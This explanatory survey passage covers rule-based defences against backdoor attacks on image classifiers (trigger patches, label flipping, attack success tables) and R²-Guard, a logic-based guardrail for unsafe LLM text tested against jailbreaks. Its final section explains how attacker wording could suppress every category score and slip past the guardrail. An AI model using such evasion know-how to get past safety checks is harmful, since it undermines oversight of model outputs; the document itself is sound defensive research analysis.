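In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), Corallo and colleagues measured how much correct rules protect against an attacker who tampers with the training data. They compared plain neural networks with DeepProbLog, which feeds the outputs of neural networks into a logic program. Both used the same image network and training data. The attacker added a trigger to 10% of the training images and changed their labels.

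In the arithmetic tasks, the system receives one digit as a picture and another as a plain number, which the attacker can't alter. It must output their sum or product. In the clothing task, it receives a picture of one item and the name of another, and its answer must be compatible with the named item. In the driving task, it derives 21 concepts from one picture of a street and uses rules to choose the car's actions.

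The next table shows how often a small visible patch produced the attacker's chosen answer. The last column gives what Corallo and colleagues call reachability, the largest share of test cases in which any single false concept would produce that answer.

| Task and target | Plain network | With rules | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
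| Multiplication, 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Clothing, T-shirt | 99.4% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| Clothing, bag | 99.9% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Driving, stop | 97.9% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Driving, forward and stop together | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

With the rules in place, reachability closely predicts how often an attack succeeds. If the network reads every triggered digit as a 7, the sum is 13 only when the second digit is 6, which happens in about one case in ten. An attack that targets a product of 13 never succeeds, because no two single digits multiply to 13. But the rules give no protection when the target is a product of 0, because misreading one digit as 0 always makes the product 0.

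The rules helped much less when any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. In the addition task, the patch still succeeded in 92.6% of cases against the system with rules, compared with 98.4% against the plain network. An attack that slightly warps the image succeeded more often against the system with rules (86.4%) than against the plain network (55.6%).

Much of the protection in the arithmetic tasks came from the second digit, which the attacker couldn't change. Road-sign recognition is more like the driving task, where every concept also comes from one picture. In that task, the rules blocked only a combination that was impossible in itself. All eleven wrong answers for a KEMLP stop sign are possible signs, so the rules don't exclude any of them in advance.

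### Who supplies the rules

Experts can write the rules when a class has a legal or scientific definition. Gürel and colleagues needed only 24 rules for their traffic signs, and anyone can check them against a highway code. Writing rules takes much longer when there are many classes, or when people recognise an object without being able to say how.

Attribute tables scale better. Each row is a class, each column is a property, and a program can turn every cell into a rule. With the 50 animals and 85 attributes in CARE's animal task, a table has 4,250 cells. Developers can also read the distance between any two classes from the table, so they can find pairs that are too close before training anything. But someone has to fill in the cells, and an attribute such as "grey" may not be true of every animal in the class.

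WordNet, a database of English words, records relations such as "a lion is a kind of big cat". Developers can easily convert these into hierarchy rules. The rules can reveal a contradiction between "lion" and "not a big cat", but they rarely help distinguish a lion from a tiger, because both are big cats. They also don't describe what either animal looks like.

Language models can write rules for almost any set of classes, but the rules aren't always useful. In *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a model given only the names of the classes proposed an allergic response as a visual clue for basophils, a type of white blood cell. Basophils are involved in allergies, but a microscope image of a cell doesn't show an allergic response. For dense housing in satellite images, the model proposed high demand for housing.

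Sinha and colleagues have a vision-language model, which processes images and text, list what is visible in some training images. A language model then uses these lists to write rules with up to three conditions each, and discards the rules it rates as implausible. For a new image, a vision-language model estimates how likely each condition is to hold. The system then averages the rules' result with an ordinary prediction.

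| Dataset | Vision-language model alone | With rules from class names | With rules from images too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 41.33% | 48.00% | 57.33% |
| Blood cells | 11.55% | 13.56% | 18.09% |
| Skin conditions | 5.05% | 5.05% | 8.54% |

These figures are for one of the models they tested. Rules based on images were better, and Sinha and colleagues report up to 50% fewer invented conditions. But accuracy is still very low on the medical datasets. There are only eight types of blood cell, so random guessing would get about one in eight right.

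*Concept-RuleNet* focuses on accuracy and readable explanations, and its experiments don't include attacks. In the tests above, the same vision-language model made the ordinary prediction and checked the conditions, so an attack on that model could affect both of the results being averaged. Separate detectors are meant to avoid this shared weakness. Language models may help draft rules, but a system that must withstand attacks would still need people to check the rules and independent detectors to apply them.

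### Rules for detecting unsafe text

The same design also works on text. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) applies it to guardrails, programs that check a language model's inputs and outputs. Separate models estimate the probability that a text belongs to each of several unsafe categories, and another estimates whether it is unsafe overall. Many earlier guardrails treat the categories independently, although some categories imply others.

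R²-Guard uses two kinds of rules. Direct rules connect a category to the final answer, such as "self-harm content is unsafe". Indirect rules connect categories to one another, such as "an intention to self-harm is self-harm content". A Markov logic network combines the rules with the models' probabilities. Because the number of possible true/false combinations doubles with each added category, Kang and Li also offer a faster version that groups related categories and processes one group at a time using probabilistic circuits.

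Suppose the overall model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.48, the self-harm model gives 0.60, and the direct rule has a weight of 2. The rule multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by e² / (0.4e² + 0.6) = 2.08, which raises the probability to 0.66. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the system now detects a case that the overall model alone would have missed.

With positive weights, these rules cannot lower the probability of "unsafe". "Unsafe" always satisfies every direct rule, while "safe" breaks the rule for each category that is present. The indirect rules affect both answers equally. The rules can therefore repair misses but not false alarms, and they tend to create some new false alarms unless developers adjust the threshold.

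Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with eight other guardrails on six collections of test texts. They report that it outperformed LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, by 30.2% on the ToxicChat collection and by 59.5% against jailbreak attacks, which are inputs designed to get past a language model's safeguards. They used four existing jailbreak methods, one of them white-box. Weights learned from simulated scores worked about as well as those learned from real examples. They could also add a new category by editing the rules, without retraining the whole guardrail.

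These results suggest that linking related detectors can also help when the target has no fixed shape. But people still have to specify the rules, and text categories have no legally defined feature like a stop sign's octagonal shape. All the category models also process the same text, so an attacker's wording could lower every category's probability at once. The direct rules could then correct almost nothing. In the example, if the self-harm probability is 0.05 instead of 0.60, the rule raises the probability of "unsafe" only from 0.48 to 0.49.
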